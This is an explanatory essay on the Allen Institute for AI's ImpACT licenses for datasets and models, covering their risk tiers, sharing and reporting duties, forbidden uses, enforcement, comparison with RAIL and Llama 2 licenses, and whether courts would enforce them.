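# The AI2 ImpACT Licenses: Risk-Tiered Licensing for AI Data and Models

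## What the licenses are and why AI2 wrote them

The AI2 ImpACT Licenses are three licenses for AI datasets and models. The Allen Institute for AI (AI2, now spelled Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, published them in the summer of 2023. AI2 rated each dataset or model it released under them as low, medium or high risk, and the rating determined which license applied and therefore how freely users could pass the material on. All three licenses prohibited certain uses, such as military surveillance. Anyone who released something they had built from AI2's material also had to publish a short form describing it and its purpose. AI2 calls a dataset or model under these terms an "artifact". The name ImpACT comes from the institute's four stated values: impact, accountability, collaboration and transparency.

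### Licenses and restrictions on use

Copyright law gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it. A license is an agreement in which the owner lets other people do some of these things, usually on conditions. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, say a license must at least include an owner who grants the permission, a person or organization that receives it, the property being licensed, and the restrictions. Under AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), version 2.0 of the low-risk text, a person agrees to the terms by clicking a button or using the artifact, without having to sign anything. If that person breaks the terms, the owner has to notice and act, as a last resort by suing for breach of contract or for infringement.

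Ordinary open-source licenses deliberately do not restrict what software is used for. Under MIT and Apache 2.0, two of the most common, anyone who keeps the required notices may run the code in a hospital or a missile. The Open Source Definition, the standard for whether a license counts as open source, forbids discrimination against any group of people or any "field of endeavor". The well-known license for JSON, a format for passing data between servers and web pages, breaks this rule by requiring that "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues doubt that this line has much force, since most users can persuade themselves that what they are doing isn't evil.

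Behavioral-use licensing replaces the appeal to goodness with a list of specific forbidden uses. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) dates the idea to 2018. Contractor and colleagues showed how to base such clauses on what developers already know about their systems. One of their examples is a weather model that was trained on data from the northeastern United States and made very poor forecasts for other places. Their clause forbids using it outside that region. The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licenses, reserves the name Responsible AI License (RAIL) for licenses that restrict uses in this way and require everyone downstream to keep at least the same restrictions. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, McDuff and colleagues counted 209 repositories under RAIL licenses in September 2022 and 4,035 in January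 2023, by then about a tenth of all model repositories with a license.

### OLMo, Dolma and the launch

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, founded AI2 in 2014. On May 11, 2023, AI2 announced that it would build OLMo (Open Language Model), a large language model for researchers. It promised to publish the finished weights (the numbers a model learns in training) along with the training data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. The first release, OLMo 7B, came out in February 2024, as Axios reported in *Allen Institute for AI releases fully open-source large language model* (2024). AI2 trained it on Dolma, a collection of about three trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) from web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopedias.

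A release on that scale means giving up control. A company that keeps its model behind a website can cut off a customer who misuses it, but an institute that lets people download the weights can rely only on its legal terms. Many research groups have no lawyers to write such terms, and McDuff and colleagues observe that these groups often have to choose between releasing with no restrictions and not releasing at all. AI2 had a legal department, which was already working with the OLMo team in May, when the announcement promised openness "with very limited exceptions and under suitable licensing".

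The idea for a license predates that announcement. At AI2's 2022 hackathon, Alvaro Herrasti, a researcher on its PRIOR team, pitched a "software license for the common good", GeekWire reported the following year. AI2's general counsel, Jennifer Dumas, led a group of legal, ethics and research staff that took up the idea. The subject changed during the project, and the finished licenses do not cover software. Dumas recalled that the group "sort of flipped how we thought about it" and arrived at licensing by risk.

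AI2 launched its own licenses even though it already knew the RAIL approach. In March 2023, a few months before the launch, it hosted a legal hackathon with the RAIL Initiative, Hugging Face and BigScience, the research collaboration that had built the language model BLOOM. The organizers wanted law students to do about 50 hours of research each, partly on a taxonomy of behavioral-use clauses. They wrote in their plan that such clauses still needed standard wording, and that lawyers were still debating how training data, models and model outputs relate to one another (BigScience, 2023). It is unclear how much of the students' work reached the ImpACT texts.

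AI2 launched the licenses between May 11 and August 7, 2023. In May it was still working out how to release OLMo. AI2's *News Articles* list gives the date August 7 for a GeekWire article that describes the licenses as recently launched and refers to an AI2 blog post about them. AI2 released Dolma, with a medium-risk rating, later that month; Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) dates the release to August.

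The licenses cover data and models. AI2's summary of the licenses defines data as raw data curated into a dataset for training a model, evaluating it or tuning it to follow instructions, and defines models as weights and parameters. The licenses don't cover code, which AI2 releases under a standard open-source license such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. Services that AI2 hosts and people use through a website or programming interface have separate terms of service.

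Because the licenses don't cover code, a user could build a different corpus with AI2's data-processing tools and have no obligations to AI2 beyond the usual open-source notices. The licenses also exclude hosted services, but this exclusion concerns the service and its own terms. An outsider who adapts an ImpACT model and puts the result online is still distributing it, so the license applies. Hugging Face hosts a model released under the medium-risk license and a dataset released under the low-risk one, with exceptions for some parts of the dataset.

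### AI2's reasons

In its August newsletter, AI2 (2023) presented the licenses as an interim measure, since regulation can help but takes time. AI2 was right about the timing. In July the White House had obtained voluntary commitments from companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, but GeekWire found few details of how they would work. The European Union's institutions reached a provisional deal on their AI Act only in December. Even then, Paul Keller of Open Future judged that the deal let open-source models provide less transparency and documentation than proprietary ones. That helps AI2's case, since its licenses required disclosure in that area.

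Slow legislation is a reason to act, but it doesn't by itself show that a license is the right response. A license binds only the people who take an artifact under its terms. Someone who wants to run a disinformation campaign can look for a model with laxer terms, or ignore the terms and hope the owner won't find out. Contractor and colleagues answer that large organizations have their lawyers check the license of any software they adopt, so many would police themselves to avoid a lawsuit. This seems plausible for companies and hospitals, but much less so for anonymous users.

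McDuff and colleagues also argue that developers can tailor restrictions to a particular system, which seems a stronger argument for licenses than speed. A translation system with a high error rate, for example, may be fine for recreation but dangerous for medical documents. Legislators cannot easily write that kind of judgment into general rules, but the developer knows the error rate and can restrict the license accordingly. Yet AI2 made little use of this advantage. It describes the list of forbidden uses as common to all three licenses, and the risk tiers differ mainly in the right to share.

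ImpACT's most distinctive idea is that an artifact's type is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. GeekWire gives the example of public data and health data, which are both datasets, though someone could do far more harm with health data. AI2 argues that traditional licenses base rights on an artifact's type, and it preferred to base them on its level of risk. A group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists would assess each artifact and assign the level.

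The example is sound, but health data could already come with tighter terms than a scrape of the public web before AI2 wrote its licenses. Contractor and colleagues describe data license agreements that an owner draws up for one dataset, one recipient and one purpose. They also mention that Stanford's Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging makes users of its datasets accept a research-use agreement. AI2 added a tiered set of three standard licenses, so it didn't have to draft new terms for each release.

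Licenses probably also need to take the type of artifact into account. AI2 calls its licenses "artifact-agnostic", but McDuff and colleagues write that responsible AI licenses are "*not* broadly artifact-agnostic", because a finished application, source code and a model may each need different conditions. Developers seem to agree with them. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) analyzes 308 licenses that people made with a tool that builds a license from the restrictions they select. On average, they chose the most restrictions for models and the fewest for source code. AI2 also distinguishes between artifacts in practice, since it left code out and wrote separate disclosure questions for data and models. Only the right to share depends on the risk rating instead of the type of artifact, which makes sense because a dataset full of medical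 records and a model that can reproduce them probably deserve the same caution.

AI2 also wanted more disclosure about what goes into AI systems and where its own work ends up. Anyone who releases a derivative of an artifact, such as a modified dataset or a fine-tuned model, has to complete a Derivative Impact Report first and make it public. GeekWire expected the reports to cover intended use, funding, energy consumption and the origin of the data. That information would be useful to researchers, because a model's behavior depends heavily on its training data and outsiders often cannot see the data.

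It is unclear how much information the reports would provide. AI2 designed the form to take a few minutes and relied on the "honesty and integrity" of the people filling it in. They could post the completed report anywhere the public could read it for free. AI2 planned to show the reports on its own website "in the future", but until it did, a researcher who wanted an overview would have had to search individual repositories.

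Jesse Dodge, an AI2 research scientist who worked closely with the lawyers, described a broader motive to GeekWire. He said companies were benefiting from academic research without sharing their own advances, and AI2 wanted to be "as open as possible" to counter this. That aim is slightly at odds with licenses that stop users from passing on medium-risk and high-risk artifacts. The developers whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed also wanted to share their work but worried about what people would do with it.

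David Atkinson, who was in-house counsel at AI2 from June 2023 to January 2025, came to think the institute had struck the wrong balance between openness and responsible development. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) names AI2 among the advocates who often put openness first. He proposes legal protection for research releases only if they come from nonprofits, exclude commercial use and go to verified researchers. The ImpACT gate on Hugging Face is light by that standard because it automatically grants access to anyone who accepts the license and completes the form.

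Finally, AI2 hoped that other people would adapt the licenses. Opinions differ on which uses of AI are harmful, and Dumas told GeekWire that others should modify the license and "use their own value judgments". The 308 generated licenses suggest some interest in this, although people may generate a license without releasing anything under it. But if every institute writes its own list of forbidden uses, users have to work out how the lists differ. One developer told McDuff and colleagues that this was why their team had not modified an existing license. McDuff and colleagues therefore recommend "standardized customization", in which developers choose from a common set of clauses.

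In its summary of the licenses, AI2 promised, "as a next step", templates and other resources so that any researcher or developer could use the licenses. The summary still included that promise in January 2026, and AI2 does not appear to have published any templates. Outsiders would have needed them because the low-risk license names AI2 as a party and the reporting form is AI2's own. AI2 moved Dolma itself to an ordinary open data license in April 2024.

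## How the risk tier sets permissions and reporting duties

AI2 assigns a risk tier when it releases an artifact, but it does not appear to have published any criteria for doing so. Its summary lists what users may do at each tier but doesn't explain how AI2 chooses an artifact's tier, and the license texts don't define the tiers. Under the low-risk license, a low-risk artifact is one that AI2 has released with a reference to that license.

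Dolma shows how little an outsider can learn about a rating. *Dolma*, the data sheet that Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues released with the corpus in August 2023, gives the rating as medium but doesn't explain why. It does mention facts that could have affected the rating. Most of the documents come from an archive of web pages, and some contain personal or financial information that people had posted publicly. The team removed the kinds it could reliably detect. An ethics committee with members from inside and outside AI2 reviewed the plans for the corpus, but it is unclear whether the committee had any part in the rating. A reader can guess why Dolma wasn't rated low risk but not what would have made it high risk, so anyone copying AI2's scheme would have to devise their own test for high risk.

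AI2 also rates only its own artifacts. If a hospital fine-tunes a low-risk model on patient records, the new model may be far more dangerous than the original, but the low-risk terms still govern its release. Those terms won't prevent the hospital from publishing the model, though privacy law may.

### What each tier permits

AI2 revised the licenses within months. Version 2.0 of the low-risk text and AI2's *ImpACT License High Risk* (2024) both took effect on January 8, 2024. Dolma came out earlier, under version 1.0 of the medium-risk text. The Hugging Face user maike8888 later tried to replace the newer license with that text in *hongxi*, a proposed change to Dolma's files. Some differences between the medium-risk terms below and the other two columns may therefore come from the revision rather than from the risk tier.

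| | Low risk (version 2.0) | Medium risk (version 1.0) | High risk (version 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the artifact internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make derivatives and use them internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Share the artifact | Yes, on conditions | No | No |
| Share derivatives | Yes, on conditions | Yes, on conditions | No |
| Report before releasing a derivative | Yes, to AI2 | Yes, to the public | None |
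| Owner of derivatives | The user | The user, unless in breach | AI2 |

The use-based restrictions apply at every level, including to work that never leaves the user's building.

The ImpACT licenses define "distribution" broadly. It covers any transmission, reproduction, publication, public display or other sharing with a third party, meaning anyone except the user and AI2. It also covers access through a website or an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to a model. Some other licenses exempt API services because their customers never receive a copy of the model. The Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-BY), which maike8888 proposed to replace, does not count interaction over a network as conveying a database if no copy is transferred.

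The user can be an organization, so colleagues at one laboratory can presumably share the files. A collaborator at another university is a third party and would have to get a medium-risk corpus from AI2. For Dolma this was easy, because access on Hugging Face was granted automatically. The ban on sharing Dolma therefore did little to limit who could have it. It mainly kept AI2 as the only source, with a record of everyone who had downloaded the corpus.

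Such a record would let AI2 email people who had accepted the license about critical updates, which Soldaini and colleagues wrote it might do in exceptional cases. They also invited anyone whose personal information was in Dolma to ask for its removal, but an independent mirror could keep offering text that AI2 had deleted. These seem to be better reasons for the ban than secrecy, though AI2 doesn't give them.

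### Conditions on sharing and ownership

A license that allows distribution attaches three main conditions to it. The first is flow-down, which requires anyone sharing the material to include the use-based restrictions as an enforceable provision in whatever license or agreement governs its further use. A lab can choose its own license for a derivative, but an unmodified MIT or Apache 2.0 license doesn't meet this condition because neither restricts use. The lab has to pass on only the list of forbidden uses, so it doesn't have to make its own users file reports, for example.

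For attribution, the lab must supply a copy of the ImpACT license and a fixed sentence naming the artifact, the license and AI2 as copyright holder. It must also keep the notices that came with the artifact and state prominently what it changed. When AI2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY in April 2024, it told people who had already made derivatives that they could keep the ImpACT terms or choose different ones.

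Ownership of derivatives varies more than the summary suggests. Under the low-risk text, users who comply with the license own the derivatives they create. The medium-risk text that maike8888 restored has the same rule, but it also requires users to transfer a derivative to AI2 if their use or distribution of it breaks the agreement. That clause would give a company that had spent heavily on training a model reason to worry. The low-risk text in version 2.0 has no such clause.

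Under the high-risk license, AI2 "retains" all rights in the artifact and in any derivatives the user creates, which is an odd word to use for a derivative model that AI2 did not help train. The medium-risk license requires the user to "transfer and assign" the rights, but the high-risk license has no such requirement. AI2 clearly intends to own the user's work, but this wording might make its claim hard to enforce.

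The revision also changed how later amendments affect existing users. Under version 1.0 of the medium-risk text, AI2 could post new terms on its website without notifying anyone, and users accepted them by continuing to use the artifact. Under version 2.0 of the low-risk and high-risk texts, the version a user accepted when they got the artifact continues to govern it, which protects a lab from a change of terms in the middle of a long project.

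### A worked example

Suppose a university lab downloads a medium-risk text corpus, keeps only the scientific writing and trains a language model on it. The lab then wants to mirror the original corpus on its own server, publish the filtered subset, release the model's weights and offer the model to the public through an API.

The lab can't mirror the corpus, because that would be distributing the unmodified artifact, but it can link to AI2's page. It may also be able to get parts of the corpus elsewhere under looser terms. Dolma, for instance, included C4 (cleaned web pages) and peS2o (academic papers), which AI2 had also released under ODC-BY. A lab that downloaded these two from their own pages could redistribute them with attribution. Together they made up about 7.5% of Dolma's three trillion tokens.

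The licensee can publish the filtered subset because a modified dataset is a derivative. It must first complete and publish a Derivative Impact Report. The subset must come with the attribution materials, a notice describing the filtering, and a license containing the use-based restrictions.

In its summary, AI2 lists a model trained on its data as a derivative, so the lab can release the weights on the same conditions. The lab would file a second report, because AI2 asks slightly different questions about models and datasets. It is not entirely clear from the legal text whether such a model is a derivative.

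If the model is a derivative, offering it through an API also counts as distribution. The lab can do this, but its terms of service must bind customers to the use-based restrictions. The medium-risk license requires attribution with "copies" of a derivative, and API customers don't receive copies, so the lab might argue that it doesn't have to give them an attribution notice. AI2 closed this gap in version 2.0 of the low-risk license, which requires attribution with derivatives as well as copies of them.

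With a low-risk corpus, the lab could do all four things. It would have to include the use-based restrictions and attribution with the mirror, but it would not have to file a report, because it has not made anything new. It would have to tell AI2 the intended uses of the subset and the model before releasing them.

With a high-risk corpus, the lab could do none of them. It could still filter the corpus, train the model and use it internally without having to file a report, but AI2 would claim ownership of the filtered data and the model. The license does not mention research papers, so the lab could probably publish its findings as long as it kept the data and the model to itself. Other researchers could check those findings only if AI2 also gave them the corpus.

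### Lightly edited copies

The medium-risk license bars users from sharing an artifact "as-is" but lets them share derivatives, so a lab might delete ten documents from the corpus and call the result a derivative. By the definition alone, the lab would be right, because data derivatives include "all modifications of the Data", with no minimum amount of change.

AI2 addresses this with a no-circumvention clause in all three licenses. Users acknowledge that the license exists to promote transparency and responsible development, and they agree not to get around its requirements "directly or indirectly" or help others do so. Someone who deletes ten documents only to post the rest would seem to breach this clause.

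But honest edits can be just as small. Soldaini and colleagues removed paragraphs from Dolma that also appeared in the texts they planned to test models on, since a model that has seen the test will score too well. This removed 0.003% of the dataset. Another lab with different tests could do the same to the finished corpus for the same reason, and would then be free to publish a nearly identical copy. Because the size of an edit can't distinguish honest edits from dishonest ones, the clause has to depend on the lab's purpose, and AI2 would rarely have good evidence of that.

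I don't want to

 overstate the loophole, though. The near-copy would still carry the use-based restrictions, and the lab would have to publish a report and describe its changes. AI2 would mainly lose its position as the only source. The trick doesn't work at all for high-risk artifacts, because users can't share derivatives of those either.

### Whether a trained model is a derivative

A more serious gap concerns models trained on AI2's data. In its summary, AI2 deliberately describes derivatives broadly, including a model trained on some or all of the data and even an application that incorporates such a model. The license texts define data derivatives more narrowly, as modifications of the data and derivative works "considered copyrighted works under U.S. copyright laws".

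Training a model doesn't modify the dataset, so the model would have to qualify as a derivative work, which in US copyright law is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation or a film of a novel. The best argument for including models is that they can memorize and reproduce passages. But weights are numbers that mostly reflect patterns across an enormous number of documents. AI2 also didn't write the web pages in Dolma, so its copyright probably covers little more than the choice and arrangement of documents, which a trained model doesn't reproduce.

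The omission looks worse beside the definition of model derivatives, which covers a new model built by transferring patterns from another model's weights or output so that the new model performs similarly. That definition names distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and training on synthetic data that the original model generates. AI2 could have added a similar line about training on its datasets, so the narrow reading seems stronger on the wording alone.

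If that reading is right, the lab in the example could release its weights without flow-down, attribution or a report. The consequences are worse for high-risk data. The license requires artifacts and derivatives of that data to stay internal, but a model that is neither could be released publicly. If AI2 had rated the data high risk because it contained medical records, and the model could reproduce them, the license would not prevent the disclosure that the rating was meant to prevent. AI2 could appeal to the no-circumvention clause, but it would be hard to argue that the lab had circumvented a requirement that didn't apply to its model.

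The use-based restrictions would still bind the lab, which may not use the corpus to train a model for a forbidden purpose. But someone who downloaded the weights without terms that passed the restrictions on would not have agreed to follow them.

AI2 says its summary is not comprehensive and tells readers to rely on the full legal text when making decisions. The licenses limit the agreement to their own text and any documents they incorporate by reference, and they link to the summary only as a "human-friendly" aid. A court might still consult the summary as evidence of what AI2 meant. A cautious lab would treat its model as a derivative, at least if the data were low or medium risk, because the extra work is small.

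### The access form and the Derivative Impact Report

Users made two separate disclosures, one before they received an artifact and one before they released something made from it.

The first was a form on Hugging Face. For AI2's Dolma, it asked for the applicant's full name, organization, state or country, contact email and intended use. Applicants ticked three boxes to accept the license, to let AI2 use their information for legal notices and administration, and to certify that their answers were true. Access was automatic, so they could start downloading without anyone reviewing their stated use. A false answer might still count against them in a later dispute.

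The form did not depend on a higher risk rating. Hugging Face hosts low-risk datasets with the same kind of automatic gate.

The second disclosure was the Derivative Impact Report, which people who kept their work internal did not have to file. AI2 described it as a lighter version of a model card or dataset card, the documentation that developers often publish with their releases. Users filled in a form with basic information about the derivative and its development, including their name, email and intended use. They then received a copy of their answers by email, which served as the finished report.

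The duty to publish the report depended on the license text. Under version 1.0 of the medium-risk license, users had to post it where anyone could read it without a fee, an account or a request for personal information, and update it whenever something material changed. Under version 2.0 of the low-risk license, users can fill in the form or give AI2 similar information in writing, and they need only make good-faith efforts to make the intended uses freely available to people who may access or use the derivative. In its summary, AI2 still asks everyone to publish the report, so a low-risk user who follows the summary does more than the license requires.

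None of the license texts provides for anyone to check the reports. AI2 instead tried to make honest reporting less risky. Under both the low-risk and medium-risk texts, a user who sues a third party over information in that party's report loses the license immediately. For example, if one company reports that it trained a model on certain data and another licensee sues it over that disclosure, the second company loses its right to use AI2's artifact, without the 30 days that AI2 allows for fixing other breaches. Apache 2.0 similarly ends the patent license of anyone who sues claiming that the software infringes a patent.

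The clause doesn't cancel anyone's liability or keep a report out of court, so GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks* overstates the protection by calling it a "liability exemption". A newspaper that has never used an AI2 artifact could sue over a report that mentioned its articles, because it has no license to lose. AI2 is not a third party under the definitions, so the clause doesn't stop it from acting on what a user admits. A developer with something to hide would still have good reason to keep the report vague.

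AI2 has to rate an artifact before it can attach a license, and a user files a Derivative Impact Report only later, when a derivative is ready for release. The license texts therefore don't support GeekWire's claim that much of the information for AI2's risk assessments comes from these reports, which it says people complete "in the process of receiving the license". GeekWire may have confused the reports with the access form, which people complete before getting an artifact. AI2 could have used old reports when rating a new version of a dataset, but the licenses don't require it to. It would have received none under the high-risk license, where it marked the section on these reports "Intentionally Omitted".

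## Forbidden uses and enforcement, compared with RAIL and other licenses

AI2 lists the uses it forbids in an appendix called Exhibit A. The low-risk and high-risk licenses have the same exhibit word for word, so a higher rating takes away sharing rights but doesn't add any forbidden uses. In both texts, AI2 bars people from using an artifact or a derivative for:

- military weapons, nuclear proliferation or nuclear weapons technology
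- military surveillance, including research and development for it
- generating or spreading content without clearly disclosing that a machine wrote it
- real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, in public places for law enforcement
- fully automated decision-making with no human involved, unless the user has done the necessary checks and put safeguards in place
- predictive work in justice, policing, immigration or asylum, such as predicting that someone will commit fraud

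Users also may not help or allow anyone else to do these things.

AI2 treats academic dishonesty separately. It says that users "will not" do the six things above, but only that it "expects" them not to submit a model's output as their own work in an academic setting. AI2 reserves its harshest penalties for "restricted use cases", and an expectation probably isn't a restriction, though AI2 could point out that the sentence appears in an exhibit titled "Use-Based Restrictions". Either way, a university's own rules are better suited to dealing with student cheating.

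The restrictions vary in precision. The disclosure rule covers content "in any context", so on a literal reading, someone who drafts a birthday message with an ImpACT model must disclose that they used it. The biometric rule applies only to law enforcement, so it doesn't stop a shop from running live face recognition on its customers. For automated decisions, AI2 requires safeguards that follow "industry best practices", and a bank could easily disagree with AI2 about what those are.

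### What AI2 can do about a breach

After AI2 gives written notice of a material breach, the user has 30 days to fix it to AI2's "reasonable satisfaction". If they don't, AI2 can end the license. The user must then stop using and sharing the artifact, delete every copy, and stop using any derivative that violates the use-based restrictions.

A month to fix a violation is reasonable for a missing attribution notice but seems too long for a network of undisclosed bots in the last weeks of an election. The operators could run the bots for most of the month, shut them down and keep their license. By comparison, California's AI Transparency Act gives a developer only 96 hours to revoke a license after learning that the licensee has removed a system's ability to label its output as AI-generated (Henderson and Lemley, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, 2025).

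AI2 also doesn't specify what counts as a fix. Contractor and colleagues specify a remedy in one of their sample clauses, which *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI* (2022) reproduces. The clause requires licensees who discover they are unintentionally spreading propaganda to put countermeasures in place, including human agents.

The most unusual penalty is publicity. Users agree in advance that if AI2 ends their license over a forbidden use, it may post a prominent notice that they broke the restrictions and lost their rights. AI2 wouldn't need to go to court or prove financial loss first. The permission doesn't cover users who stop within the 30 days.

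AI2 reserves the right to cut off access "remotely or otherwise", but if a determined user has already downloaded the files, it would need an injunction, a court order to stop the misuse. To make an injunction easier to get, the license has both sides acknowledge that misuse will cause AI2 "irreparable harm" and that money damages may be impossible to measure. American courts generally look for irreparable harm before granting an injunction, although they don't have to take the parties' word for it.

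Enforcement is slightly stronger under the high-risk license. If a user continues a forbidden use after losing the license, AI2 is "entitled to specific performance", meaning a court order that makes the user keep the promises to stop and delete.

None of these measures involves a fixed fine. Users could pay the most under another clause, which requires them to defend AI2 and cover its costs if their uncured breach or unlawful use leads a third party to sue.

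### ImpACT beside RAIL and Llama 2

In their 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues compared ImpACT with six other licenses that restrict use. They collected 77 clauses from the seven licenses, and two of the researchers coded the clauses independently. The team identified 22 types of restriction. Nearly all the clauses prohibited a use outright, though a few had exceptions, such as AI2's rule on automated decisions.

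All six other licenses in the comparison forbid exploiting or harming minors, breaking the law, and harassment. ImpACT's Exhibit A mentions none of these. Other parts of the license partly fill the gap by making permission conditional on obeying the law and banning exports for chemical or biological weapons. But the flow-down requirement covers only Exhibit A, so these other duties may not bind the next recipient. Of the licenses compared, however, only ImpACT and the license for GRID, a robotics platform, forbid live biometric identification for policing.

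Three other licenses are useful to compare with the ImpACT licenses. BigScience wrote its OpenRAIL-M for the BLOOM models, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes it as the first OpenRAIL license designed for models. *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* presents a set of licenses for researchers who release models or code with their papers. Meta wrote its own license for Llama 2, a family of language models whose weights anyone can download after accepting the terms.

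| | ImpACT | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | AI Pubs RAIL | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts covered | Datasets and models | Models | Models and source code, under separate licenses | Meta's Llama 2 models |
| Examples of forbidden uses | Military surveillance, live biometric policing, undisclosed machine text | Harassment, verifiably false information, predicting crime | Harassment, harmful use of personal information, breaking the law | Harassment, violence, unlicensed medical or legal practice, improving other language models |
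| Sharing | Depends on the risk tier | Allowed if the restrictions go with it | Allowed in the open versions; other versions permit research use only | Allowed on conditions, with extra requirements above 700 million monthly users |
| Disclosure | Report before releasing a low-risk or medium-risk derivative | None | None in the open versions | Tell end users about known dangers |

AI2's ImpACT licenses let people make derivatives of high-risk artifacts as long as they keep the derivatives internal. McDuff and colleagues misdescribe this term when they write that the licenses "do not allow derivatives" of those artifacts.

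Llama 2's ban on improving other language models protects Meta's business, and ImpACT has no equivalent. A company could train a direct competitor to an AI2 model on a medium-risk corpus and sell it, if it met the conditions on derivatives. Meta dropped its ban in the Llama 3.1 license and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derivative model's name.

### One list for every kind of artifact

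AI2 uses one list of forbidden uses for both data and models, which conflicts with McDuff and colleagues' view that responsible AI licenses have to fit the artifact. They held half-hour interviews with four researchers and developers who had released projects under such licenses. One, a roboticist, needed terms about physical destruction that other licenses lacked. Similarly, the developers of a code-writing model used CodeML OpenRAIL, which has a clause against malware.

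At least one of the restrictions in Exhibit A seems to fit models better than datasets. The rule about undisclosed machine-generated text makes sense for a language model, but a corpus doesn't generate anything. To apply the rule to a corpus, AI2 would have to argue that someone who trained a chatbot on it had used the corpus for the "purposes of" whatever the chatbot's customers later posted. The ban on military surveillance is easier to apply to a dataset, since an army could use one to build a surveillance system.

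A common list has a practical advantage for a lab combining several AI2 artifacts, since the lab has only one set of restrictions to check. McDuff and colleagues expect that a project mixing different responsible AI licenses will usually have to follow the strictest restrictions among them. AI2 could have kept most of this advantage with a common core of restrictions and a few additions for each type of artifact. The RAIL license generator works roughly like this, with 10 mandatory clauses and 15 optional ones.

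The people who used that generator also had different priorities from AI2, which put military uses first. They often chose clauses about disinformation and seldom chose ones about warfare or bodily harm, as McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) report in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*. The researchers suspect that users considered physical harm from a generative model less likely rather than less serious.

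### Adoption and monitoring

Licenses with use restrictions spread quickly and then lost ground to ordinary open-source licenses. In January 2024, McDuff and colleagues found 174,163 model repositories on Hugging Face with a license. RAIL licenses covered 41,700 of them (24.0%), second only to Apache at 38.1%. Text-to-image models were the most common type under RAIL, largely because Stable Diffusion had adopted a RAIL license. RAIL ranked fourth by downloads, so many of these repositories probably had few users.

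By the 2025 study, RAIL's share of licensed models had fallen to 12.1%, compared with 61.5% for open-source licenses such as MIT and Apache. McDuff and colleagues still describe adoption as increasing, which is true of the absolute number. Almost 650,000 of the 1.7 million models they examined had a license, so RAIL covered roughly 78,000, nearly twice the earlier count. In the later study, "RAIL" also includes any license with behavioral-use clauses, while Llama 2's license was counted separately in the earlier one, so the fall in share might be steeper under a consistent definition.

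Some developers have changed how they license their models. DeepSeek restricted uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT license. Stable Diffusion's developers switched from a restrictive license to an open-source one and back. McDuff and colleagues attribute such changes partly to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardized or tested in court.

Monitoring is a more basic problem. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking whether people follow these licenses "severely lacking". Software can find licensed code in a project, but it can't detect whether the owner uses the project to predict crimes. Large companies might have the staff to investigate, but a university group probably doesn't. The researchers suggest a public forum for complaints, watermarks in a model's output, and fingerprints that identify the model. Watermarks and fingerprints could show which model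 someone had used, but a person would still have to judge whether the use was forbidden.

AI2 had a small advantage in enforcement because it required Derivative Impact Reports, which OpenRAIL licenses don't. These reports could help AI2 spot careless users, though not dishonest ones.

### Whether a court would enforce the terms

If AI2 did find a violation, it might not win in court. Kate Downing raised doubts about licenses of this kind in a July 2023 post titled *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"*. AI2 was aware of the debate, since its page of licensing resources for developers lists, alongside the ImpACT texts, two pieces that argue against such licenses. Henderson and Lemley make the most detailed legal objection. They doubt that model developers own a copyright in what they are licensing.

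The argument against copyright in model weights begins with authorship. The US Copyright Office protects a work only if a human had creative control over it. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the weights, which are the billions of numbers in a model. Copyright also doesn't cover a procedure or method of operation, which is arguably what weights are.

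Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from compiled software, which copyright protects even though it is also a string of numbers that no human wrote directly. They argue that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no such human original. This distinction seems fair, although no court appears to have decided whether copyright protects weights.

The case for copyright is somewhat stronger for datasets. US law has no separate database right, but it protects a compilation if someone selected or arranged the contents creatively. Henderson and Lemley think scraping everything available wouldn't qualify, but deliberate filtering might. AI2 would then have, at most, a narrow copyright in its selection of documents for Dolma.

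Without copyright, AI2 would have to rely on contract law. It would have a good case against people who accepted the license on Hugging Face, because American courts generally enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept. Courts are much less willing to enforce terms that are only posted on a website, so AI2 has a weaker claim to bind people who use an artifact without clicking to accept.

A contract also binds only the people who made it. Suppose a licensee reposts a low-risk model without its terms and a stranger downloads it. If AI2 owned a copyright in the weights, it could sue the stranger for infringement, because copyright applies to everyone. Without a copyright, it could pursue only the licensee. Flow-down is supposed to prevent this, but after one careless upload the terms no longer reach later users. Henderson and Lemley observe that people regularly repost models with the license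 changed or missing.

Even a valid contract could be unenforceable because state law governs contracts, and federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. It can do so even when copyright doesn't protect the material.

Courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit held that a simple two-party contract differs enough from copyright to remain enforceable. Many courts follow it. The Second Circuit took a stricter view in 2022, when Genius, a lyrics website, sued Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that it couldn't use its terms of service to control copying of them. ImpACT is governed by the law of Washington State, whose federal courts are in the Ninth Circuit, and Henderson and Lemley are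 unsure where that circuit stands.

They expect terms that restrict copying or competition to be the hardest to enforce. Narrow responsible-use terms are more likely to be enforceable, especially when they have little to do with copying. By that reasoning, AI2's ban on weapons work is fairly safe from legal challenge because it concerns what someone does with an artifact. The bans on sharing medium-risk and high-risk artifacts are more vulnerable because they restrict copying and distribution, which copyright law governs. AI2's risk tiers, its main innovation, are therefore probably harder to enforce than its list of forbidden uses.

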